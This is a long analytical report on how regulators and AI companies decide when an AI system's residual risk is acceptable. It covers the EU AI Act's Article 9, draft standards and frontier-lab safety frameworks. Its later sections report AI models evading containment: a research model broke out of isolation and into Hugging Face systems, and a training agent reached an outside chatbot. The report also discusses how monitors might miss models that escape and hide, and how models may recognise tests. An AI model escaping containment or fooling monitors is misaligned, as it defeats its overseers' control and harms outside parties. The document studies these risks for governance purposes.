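Richard and colleagues suggest keeping an unchanged copy of the system that passed testing, and regularly giving the copy and the live system the same inputs. If their answers differ too much, the organisation would have to approve the system again, which makes the decision to use it "a continuing act". Where testers can't produce evidence, Richard and colleagues would assign the remaining uncertainty to an owner and define the conditions under which its acceptance expires.

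Nobody has tested this proposal in military operations. The review covers only public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and it infers the weaknesses of current tests from how agents work rather than from trials. It also sets no threshold for how much an agent's behaviour must change before the organisation should retest the agent, restore an earlier version or retire it, so the owner of the uncertainty would have to rely on judgement.

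Part of the idea would fit easily into M-25-21. OMB already requires the person who accepts the risk to sign, and agencies must plan to reassess a system after significant modifications. Waivers must be recertified every year, but an ordinary risk acceptance has no end date. If OMB added one, an official would have to review the evidence again or let the permission lapse. Some officials would no doubt renew out of habit, so the independent reviewer should see the new evidence too.

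## The EU AI Act: when residual risk counts as acceptable

OMB makes an official sign for the residual risk but sets no limit on it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company may sell a high-risk AI system in the EU only if the system's residual risk is acceptable, though the Act does not define "acceptable". Authorities can fine a company that breaks this rule up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The rule was due to take effect for most systems in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it shortly beforehand.

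### Which products and companies the rule covers

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of product safety law or because of what people use it for. The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The other route covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, marking exams, scoring borrowers, policing and deciding who gets public benefits (so it would have covered Amsterdam's Smart Check). A listed system is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task, but systems that profile people cannot be exempt. General-purpose models have separate rules and a code of practice.

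The Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants under its own name is a provider, even if another company developed the software. An employer that buys it is a deployer. The 2026 changes kept these definitions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

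An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants may also have turned it into a high-risk system by accident, which would make the employer a provider with a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must then tell the employer about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Makers have an obvious reason to put this exclusion in their terms, which would leave the employer to judge the risk of a model it knows very little about.

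### Article 9 applied to a recruitment tool

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. Suppose a firm sells a tool that scores job applications. Its customers together receive 100,000 applications a year and invite the top fifth of applicants to an interview. These numbers are invented.

The firm starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the tool poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use it as intended. One risk is that the tool marks people down for career breaks, which would mostly hurt women. The firm must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

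Next, the provider estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using a tool built for hiring office staff to select nurses. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants in general but 15% of those who have taken a career break. If 10,000 qualified applicants a year have taken a career break, 500 more of them miss an interview than would at the general rate.

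Then the firm adopts measures, of which Article 9 lists three kinds:

- Design. The firm must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". It retrains the tool without the dates of past jobs, and the wrongful rejection rate for people with career breaks falls from 15% to 11%. The number of extra lost interviews falls from 500 to 100.
- Controls, for risks that design can't eliminate. The tool now holds back every rejection near the cut-off until a recruiter has read the application. This rescues half of the wrongly rejected applicants in both groups, so the number falls to 50.
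- Information and, where appropriate, training. The instructions warn employers which jobs the firm has not tested the tool for, and the firm trains recruiters to question the scores.

The Act's wording implies an order for these measures without stating one, since controls are for risks that remain after design. A firm that could have fixed the fault but only warned employers about it would not comply.

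The firm must also test the tool before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. Suppose it decides that the gap in wrongful rejections, before any recruiter steps in, must be under 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. It tests the retrained tool on 500 qualified applicants with a career break and 500 without, and finds rates of 11% and 10%. The upper bound on the gap is then

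$$0.01 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.11 \times 0.89 + 0.10 \times 0.90}{500}} \approx 0.042,$$

or 4.2 points. The tool fails, even though the measured gap is only half the threshold. To pass with the same measured gap, the firm would need about 5,000 applicants in each group. This part of Article 9 is stricter than NIST's framework, under which a firm can choose its tolerance after seeing the results.

Finally, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be acceptable. The firm has to decide whether 50 lost interviews a year are acceptable, and make similar decisions about the risks to applicants with disabilities, applicants writing in a second language and everyone's privacy. It then has to judge these risks together, because someone who belongs to several of these groups may do much worse than the firm would expect from the separate figures.

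Measures can also work against each other. To check for bias against disabled applicants, the firm needs data on disability, and holding it puts privacy at risk. The 2026 amendment allows providers to process sensitive data for this purpose when strictly necessary, but they must limit access and delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

### What testing and Article 9 leave out

Passing the test is not enough to meet the firm's duty under Article 9. Under the Act, firms test a system to find suitable measures and to check that it performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. They must judge separately whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the tool passed with a gap of 1.5 points and an easy design change would have cut the gap to 0.5, the firm would still have failed to reduce the risk as far as technically feasible.

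Article 9 also excludes risks that the provider can't reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. Suppose fifty employers in one city buy the same hiring tool. An applicant whom it misjudges could lose fifty interviews instead of one. The provider can do little about how many employers choose its product, so it could argue that this risk doesn't belong in the overall residual risk it has to judge, even though that applicant may suffer more harm than the provider estimated for any individual.

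The total also excludes risks that nobody could reasonably foresee, so it is narrower than residual risk in ISO's sense. The provider must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but the step that calls for measures refers only to risks from intended use. A later paragraph refers to all the risks the provider has evaluated, so a provider would be unwise to assume that misuse risks need no measures.

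### What happens after release

Under Article 72, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The provider uses the findings in its risk management process, so a risk that was acceptable at launch may stop being acceptable.

Monitoring a recruitment tool is difficult because employers don't find out how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Banks have the same problem with rejected borrowers. Employers could interview a small random sample of the applicants the tool rejects and compare them with those it recommends. But employers would have to pay for this, and the tool's provider can't easily make them do it.

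Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a recruitment tool could count as one. But a single unfair rejection looks like any other rejection, so unless someone compares rejection rates between groups, the provider won't become aware of the incident and the 15-day period won't start.

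Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. The employer must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, make sure any input data it controls is suitable, and give trained people the authority to oversee the tool. It must also tell applicants it is using the tool. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use.

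Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and what they will do if the harm occurs, and send the results to the authority. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance. A city that bought the recruitment tool would need an assessment, but a supermarket chain would not, even if it hired far more people. Only the provider has to conclude that the risk is acceptable, whether or not Article 27 applies. The provider may never have seen the workplace where the employer uses its tool.

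The 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, lightened some of these duties (official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. It must now adopt guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027. Providers still need a plan, but they will probably have more freedom over what goes into it. Deployers can also reuse parts of their data protection assessments in the fundamental rights assessment.

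The amendment also changed who receives some incident reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office then informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The new paragraph doesn't mention the authority in the country where the incident happened, which would have received the report under the original rule. If a tool made by a company in Ireland discriminated against applicants in Poland, the Polish authority might not be told.

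### Acceptable to whom, and by what measure

Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't say who judges it or by what measure. In practice, the provider judges first. The provider of a recruitment tool also assesses its own compliance before sale, without an outside body.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, taking account of the state of the art. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this test unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. A company can nearly always do more to reduce a risk, so a literal reading gives it no stopping point. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and allowed costs and benefits to count. They also wanted detailed guidance from regulators and a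 real say for the people affected, because deciding which risks are acceptable involves value judgements.

Whether the recruitment tool's residual risk is acceptable depends on the test used. After all the firm's measures, 50 people a year still lose an interview because of a career break. If recruiters could remove this gap by rereading all 80,000 rejected applications at €3 each, it would cost €240,000 a year, or €4,800 per lost interview. If one interview in five leads to a job, that is €24,000 per lost job, not counting the other mistakes the recruiters would correct.

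If the firm had to reduce the risk as far as possible, it would have to build in the rereading. If it only had to reduce the risk at reasonable cost, people could disagree about whether the rereading was required. An employer might think €24,000 is too much to spend on each job, while an applicant who lost a year's salary might think it cheap. The answer may depend on whom the firm asks, because the employer pays for the rereading and the applicant bears the risk.

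The final Act moved partway toward Fraser and Bello y Villarino's position. It replaced "as far as possible" with "in as far as technically feasible" and limited Article 9 to risks the provider can reasonably reduce. But its test of acceptability doesn't mention costs or benefits. It also dropped a sentence from the Commission's draft that would have required providers to tell users about the residual risks. Article 13 still requires instructions that describe foreseeable circumstances in which the system may create risks, but an employer won't necessarily learn why the provider thought those risks acceptable. A non-binding recital encourages providers to document and explain their choices and to involve outside stakeholders when relevant.

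*Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, tries to fill the gap by linking acceptable residual risk to the established legal principles of precaution, proportionality and keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In safety law, ALARP means that a company must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Controls should be stricter for more severe and uncertain risks.

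This seems the most sensible reading of the Act, since it gives a firm a point at which to stop reducing risk and still places the burden on the firm. But ALARP works best when people roughly agree on how bad a harm is, as they do about deaths in a factory. It is harder to apply to discrimination, because many people would object to putting any price on it. Discrimination law also applies separately, so calling the risk acceptable doesn't make unlawful discrimination lawful.

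### The medical-device precedent

Much of Article 9's wording comes from the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. Like Article 9, that regulation requires both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. It also sets an explicit order of priority for manufacturers, who must first make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and then give users safety information and training.

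It also requires risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient, a comparison the AI Act leaves out. Reducing risks "as far as possible" means doing so without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For example, the maker of an insulin pump need not add a safety check so cumbersome that patients stop wearing the pump. If patients with the pump have fewer dangerous episodes than patients without it, the maker has a strong argument for accepting some remaining risk of a wrong dose.

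Weighing benefits against risks is easier for medical devices because the patient who bears the risk usually gets the benefit as well. With a recruitment tool, the employer saves time and a wrongly rejected applicant gets nothing. If providers could weigh any benefit against any risk, large enough savings for employers could justify a lot of unfair rejections. It would be fairer to compare how applicants fare with and without the tool. If recruiters working alone would have wrongly rejected more people with career breaks, the tool benefits the group at risk. Amsterdam could have made this comparison because it had measured its caseworkers' bias as well as the model's.

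An independent body must assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices before sale, and manufacturers need clinical evidence that their devices work. The AI Act adopted the device regulation's wording, but for most Annex III systems it does not require an outside check on how companies apply that wording.

AI that is itself a medical device may eventually have to meet only the older test. The 2026 amendment allows the Commission to limit Article 9 and other requirements for certain regulated products if the law specific to those products protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide where this applies.

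### The draft standard

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements. The draft standard for Article 9 is prEN 18228, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

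The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The firm with the recruitment tool would therefore have to decide for itself how many lost interviews it will accept, and write down that number and its evidence for it. The draft has separate procedures for setting criteria for each residual risk and for the overall risk.

Following international safety standards, the draft defines acceptable risk as the level of risk accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an analysis of the original proposal, had already used the same definition. It bases acceptability on society's values, which is better than basing it on the provider's, but nobody has measured how many unfair rejections European society will accept. The draft notes that consultation,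 including with affected people, is useful when defining the criteria.

The draft counts any interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person never finds out. It also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which permit interference under certain legal conditions. This distinction helps because it means the acceptable level of some harms can only be zero. But most of the rights that a recruitment tool affects, such as privacy, are qualified, so the firm would still have to judge how much interference is acceptable.

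Like NIST's framework, the draft has good reason not to set levels, because no single number would suit every system. But if the final standard keeps this approach, a provider could choose lenient criteria, document them properly and be presumed to comply. The Act allows authorities to demand corrective action when a compliant system still presents a risk, but they first have to learn that there is a problem.

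The draft went out for comment in May 2026. National consultation dates varied, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 September to 11 November for Germany. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, lists a publication date of 30 March 2027. If countries approve a draft at this stage, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote under an emergency procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would then address any comments only in the next version. Objections to how the standard treats acceptable risk might therefore have to wait for a second edition.

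Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process for developing EU standards for AI. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters more than usual here because the standard refers to the values of society.

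### The postponement

The amendment delayed the high-risk rules, including Articles 9, 26 and 27, by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and by a year to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The duties to monitor and report in Articles 72 and 73 are in a chapter that already applies, but they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have also been delayed. In practice, these duties will therefore probably start on the same dates.

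The main argument for the delay is that the standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), lawmakers wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. Otherwise, each company would have had to interpret the requirements itself and might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared. Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that banks were also pleased with the delay.

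The argument against it is that people will go longer without the Act's protection from these systems. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but they mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong. Civil society groups have since urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The delay also means that more systems may never have to comply. A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 9 for years. Its maker would have a reason to put off a major redesign, including one that made the tool fairer.

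The case for waiting is strong for technical matters such as logging, where a common standard can save companies a lot of wasted work. The case is weaker for acceptable risk, because the draft standard lets the provider set the level. A firm can decide before 2027 how many unfair rejections it will tolerate, and can ask applicants what they think of that number.

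## Company frameworks: who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system is the first to judge whether the system's residual risk is acceptable. Most AI products are not in that category, so the decision depends on the company's own procedures. Some companies have those procedures certified, and some publish an internal standard. The developers of the most capable models publish frameworks for catastrophic risk.

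### Certificates and corporate standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To get a certificate, a company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and have designated managers approve the residual risks. An outside auditor checks that it does all this. A certificate is therefore fairly good evidence that someone at the company is responsible for accepting risk.

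The auditor examines the company's management and not its product, so a certificate is not evidence that the risk is low. If the firm that makes the medicines assistant had a certificate, the auditor would have looked for a procedure on dangerous answers and a manager's approval of the result, but would not have put 10,000 questions to the assistant. Two certified firms could accept very different levels of risk, such as one sick customer a day and fifty. A certificate can also cover only part of a company, so a buyer should check that it includes the product on sale.

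Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues make a more general version of this criticism in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). They argue that a decade of work on "responsible AI" (good internal process) has given outsiders no reliable way to recognise "trustworthy AI" (independently verified results in the real world).

The June 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires product teams to assess a system's impact early in development. Uses that could seriously affect someone's life chances, safety or human rights go to a central office for further review. Teams decide which error rates are acceptable and plan for the failures they can predict. If a team can't close a performance gap between demographic groups, it has to tell customers which groups may get worse results. Once the system is live, the team monitors it and follows a written plan for dealing with problems.

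A firm that followed this standard would probably have to tell the pharmacy chain that it could not show the assistant was equally safe for people writing in a second language. That is useful to know before launch. But Microsoft, like NIST, sets no general limit on error rates, so the team that wants to ship the product has a large say in what counts as acceptable.

### From a test result to a signature

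Frontier developers, which build the most capable models, worry about much larger harms, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares their published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight.

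The main documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, here in its September 2025 version.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a worrying test result leads to | At the High level, safeguards before release; at the Critical level, safeguards during development as well | A published analysis of the threat and of the company's measures against it | A response plan, and a safety case before release |
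| How the company judges the remaining risk | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it | Whether benefits to the world justify it | Whether the safety case shows it is acceptable |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by a safety group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | A corporate governance body |
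| What reopens the decision | A move to a wider stage of use, or a failed safeguard | A new report every three to six months, or a much more capable model | Monitoring after release that changes the safety case |

None of the three companies sets a numerical limit on the risk it will accept. Their frameworks also focus on severe harm, so a fault like GPT-4o's flattery would probably not have triggered any of these steps.

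In September 2026 OpenAI classified a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time. *Path to Astra* explains that, given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can still release a Critical model, but it needs stronger safeguards, which its Safety Advisory Group recommends. The company's leaders can reject the group's advice, although a board committee oversees their decision.

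An incident two months earlier, in July, had exposed a weakness in this system. During an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got past the controls keeping it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had never planned to release the model, so a review before release would not have caught the problem. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. It also required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more computing.

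OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes reviews that start earlier. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to everyday use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient. The review before staff use matters because, once staff are using the model, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

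Anthropic comes closest to a formal acceptance of residual risk. Its Risk Reports must analyse, for each threat, "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The reports must also review the company's decisions about internal models since the previous report and assess whether they still look reasonable.

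GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with narrower promises. For example, it will delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic's reason is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

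The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that many people had relied on the old promises when they made important decisions. His objection has merit even if Anthropic is right about its competitors, because a safety promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep.

Test results have also become harder to use in making decisions. In the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than its Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. That seems a sensible response to unclear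 test results, because the company does the extra work either way.

### A safety case for a training run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used similar arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

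The measures in OpenAI's November document are enough to build a simplified example:

- Claim: if a research model tries to reach the internet during training, it will not cause serious harm outside the company.
- Argument: the model works in an isolated environment, and if it gets out, a monitor detects this and stops the job. Serious harm therefore requires both safeguards to fail.
- Evidence: OpenAI has groups of its strongest models try to break the isolation. It monitors everything its frontier models generate, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
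- Doubt: the stop may come too late, or the two safeguards may fail together.

An incident on 20 September bears on the first doubt. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training exploited a badly configured part of the network to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. That is far longer than 35 seconds, but the time limit starts only when somebody gives the order, so the case needs evidence about how quickly people decide. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It now stops a job automatically when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, though this does not help with escapes the monitor misses.

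The second doubt is more serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the isolation fails in one attempt out of 100 and the monitor misses one escape out of 20. If the failures are independent, both fail in

$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$$

of attempts, or one in 2,000. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitor misses half of the models that get out, both safeguards fail in one attempt out of 200, ten times as often. In July the monitor wasn't running at all, so everything depended on the isolation. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that the monitor catches models that have already escaped, which its average detection rate doesn't provide.

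Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The third is that severe, undetected misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The report gives four arguments for this claim, and from each it concludes only that such misalignment is unlikely or somewhat unlikely. The arguments are based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training Anthropic used and tests of the finished models.

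Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a sceptic sees a 50% chance that the conclusion is wrong, and each argument cuts the odds of that to a quarter. Four independent arguments reduce the probability to about 0.4%. If all four rest on the same assumption and so count as only one, the probability is 20%. Anthropic's arguments use different evidence, but they all seem to depend partly on the company's ability to recognise misalignment when it looks for it. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several of the arguments at once.

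The report also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, checks the risk assessment. Claude may well find errors, but its review is not independent evidence of whether Claude models are safe.

Even with a safety case, somebody still has to judge whether one failure in 200 is acceptable. The advantage of a safety case over a list of test scores is that a critic can point to the step in the argument that fails.

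### What the EU's code of practice requires

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

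Companies that sign must define in advance what makes a systemic risk acceptable. They must describe and justify tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and leave a safety margin. They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then reassess the risks. As with Article 9, the company chooses its own criteria, but it must send its framework and a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, where officials can read its reasoning.

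After release, the company must keep collecting evidence about the model and give independent evaluators adequate free access to it, with some exceptions. It must update its report if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. The code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

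OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets these requirements and similar ones in California. It covers released models, but internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The July breach shows why internal models matter, because the harm to another company came from a model that had no customers.

### Accepting a risk that other people bear

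A company that accepts a residual risk usually gets the profit from release, while much of the harm falls on other people. Without pharmacists, the medicines assistant in the first example caused €100,000 of harm a day, or €3 million a month. Suppose the firm could find and fix the fault by delaying release for a month, at a cost of €2 million in profit. If it expects lawsuits to make it pay for a tenth of the harm, or €300,000, it is €1.7 million better off releasing now. But the firm and its customers together are €1 million worse off, leaving aside whatever customers gain from having the assistant a month sooner.

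This can happen without anyone at the firm being dishonest, because people who want to launch may find the case for launching more convincing, as JPMorgan's staff perhaps did with their new risk model. Lawsuits also deter catastrophic harms less effectively than smaller harms, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

Competition makes the problem worse. If five companies each sell a model that could help an attacker, and the attacker needs only one, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little. All five could therefore accept a risk that they could remove by acting together. Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.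 OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The extra signatures Anthropic requires are an improvement, especially the trust's, because its members don't profit from a release. But the people a catastrophe would harm still have no vote, and the company itself decides whether marginal risk played a "major role".

The companies reply partly by asking for rules that bind their competitors too. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. Such a law would address both the conflict of interest and the pressure from competitors, so this is a good long-term answer, but it doesn't justify the risks that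 the companies accept in the meantime.

AI companies can also point to decisions that cost them money. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for about two weeks, and it halted training again in September. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company also cancelled a model release in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he leads, had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. These decisions are evidence that safety concerns sometimes prevail inside the companies. But two of OpenAI's pauses followed containment failures, and outsiders rarely hear about proposed delays that were rejected.

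Standards also vary a lot between developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers grade companies' safety practices, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and put OpenAI first for risk assessment. It failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its grades aren't neutral. But they support the companies' point that voluntary restraint by the most careful developers leaves much of the risk in place.

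### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, announced that the company had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

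Under these arrangements, evaluators who work inside the company may be able to tell whether staff ignored a warning or chose a lenient threshold after seeing the results, which outside evaluators can't learn from the finished model alone. Publication also gives the inside evaluators some influence, since executives know that a bad decision may become public.

Outside evaluators have less power than bank examiners, however. The law gives examiners their access, and their agencies can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. By the bank regulators' test of effective challenge, the evaluators probably have the expertise and a good deal of independence, but they don't have the standing to get a decision changed. OpenAI's limits on scope and timing also matter, because an evaluator can't report on a training run outside its scope, and a report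 that comes out a month after release can't help anyone who was harmed in that month. A redaction worries outsiders less if the evaluator is allowed to say whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

Anthropic has separate rules for external reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers see the report with almost no redactions, and comment publicly on whether the redactions affect any of their disagreements with the company. Reviewing organisations can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them. But a review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and leaves out information needed to judge the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

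### What the frameworks leave unsettled

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an April 2026 review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, sorts the difficulties into three kinds: questions scientists don't agree on, conflicts with established risk management, and things everyone agrees on but few companies do properly.

The company frameworks seem to have problems of all three kinds. First, scientists don't yet know how to test a model that recognises tests. Second, in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before comparing the risk with them, but Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need. Anthropic is honest about this, but the lack of detail makes it easier for a company to settle on a standard that its model happens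 to meet. Third, safety standards have long called for companies to consider foreseeable misuse, yet Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

The review also points out that most AI risk management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, address systems with a narrow purpose. A company can define the intended use of a tool that scores job applications, but not of a model that people use for almost anything. OpenAI names ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on its governance framework, so the framework may share some of these difficulties. The review deliberately proposes no solutions, and it leaves out monitoring and reporting to keep its scope manageable.

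Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification as a remedy, based on what a product does in real use. They compare the current market to a used-car market where buyers can't tell good cars from bad. Because buyers distrust every seller's claims equally, a careful seller can't charge more for its care. Publishing a product's weaknesses doesn't solve this, because it gives critics and competitors material to use against the honest company, while a company that says little avoids such attacks. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture capital investors in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

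Their certificate would answer the main objection to ISO/IEC 42001, because a certifier would check whether the pharmacy chain's customers got ill less often after the chain introduced the assistant, not only whether a manager had signed a form. The certifier would also look for benefits, which a company needs to show to argue that a remaining risk is worth accepting.

The proposal has weaknesses. If the company pays the certifier, the conflict of interest may just move to the certifier, as it moved to the rating agencies before 2008, when the issuers of mortgage securities paid them for ratings. Evidence from real use also arrives only after release, so the first customers bear the risk while the certifier collects that evidence. Limiting the launch to ten pharmacies would keep that risk small. But no certifier can wait for outcome data on whether a model helps someone build a biological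 weapon. For that kind of risk, somebody has to judge the developer's argument before release, and independent certification would help most if it gave that job to someone outside the company.
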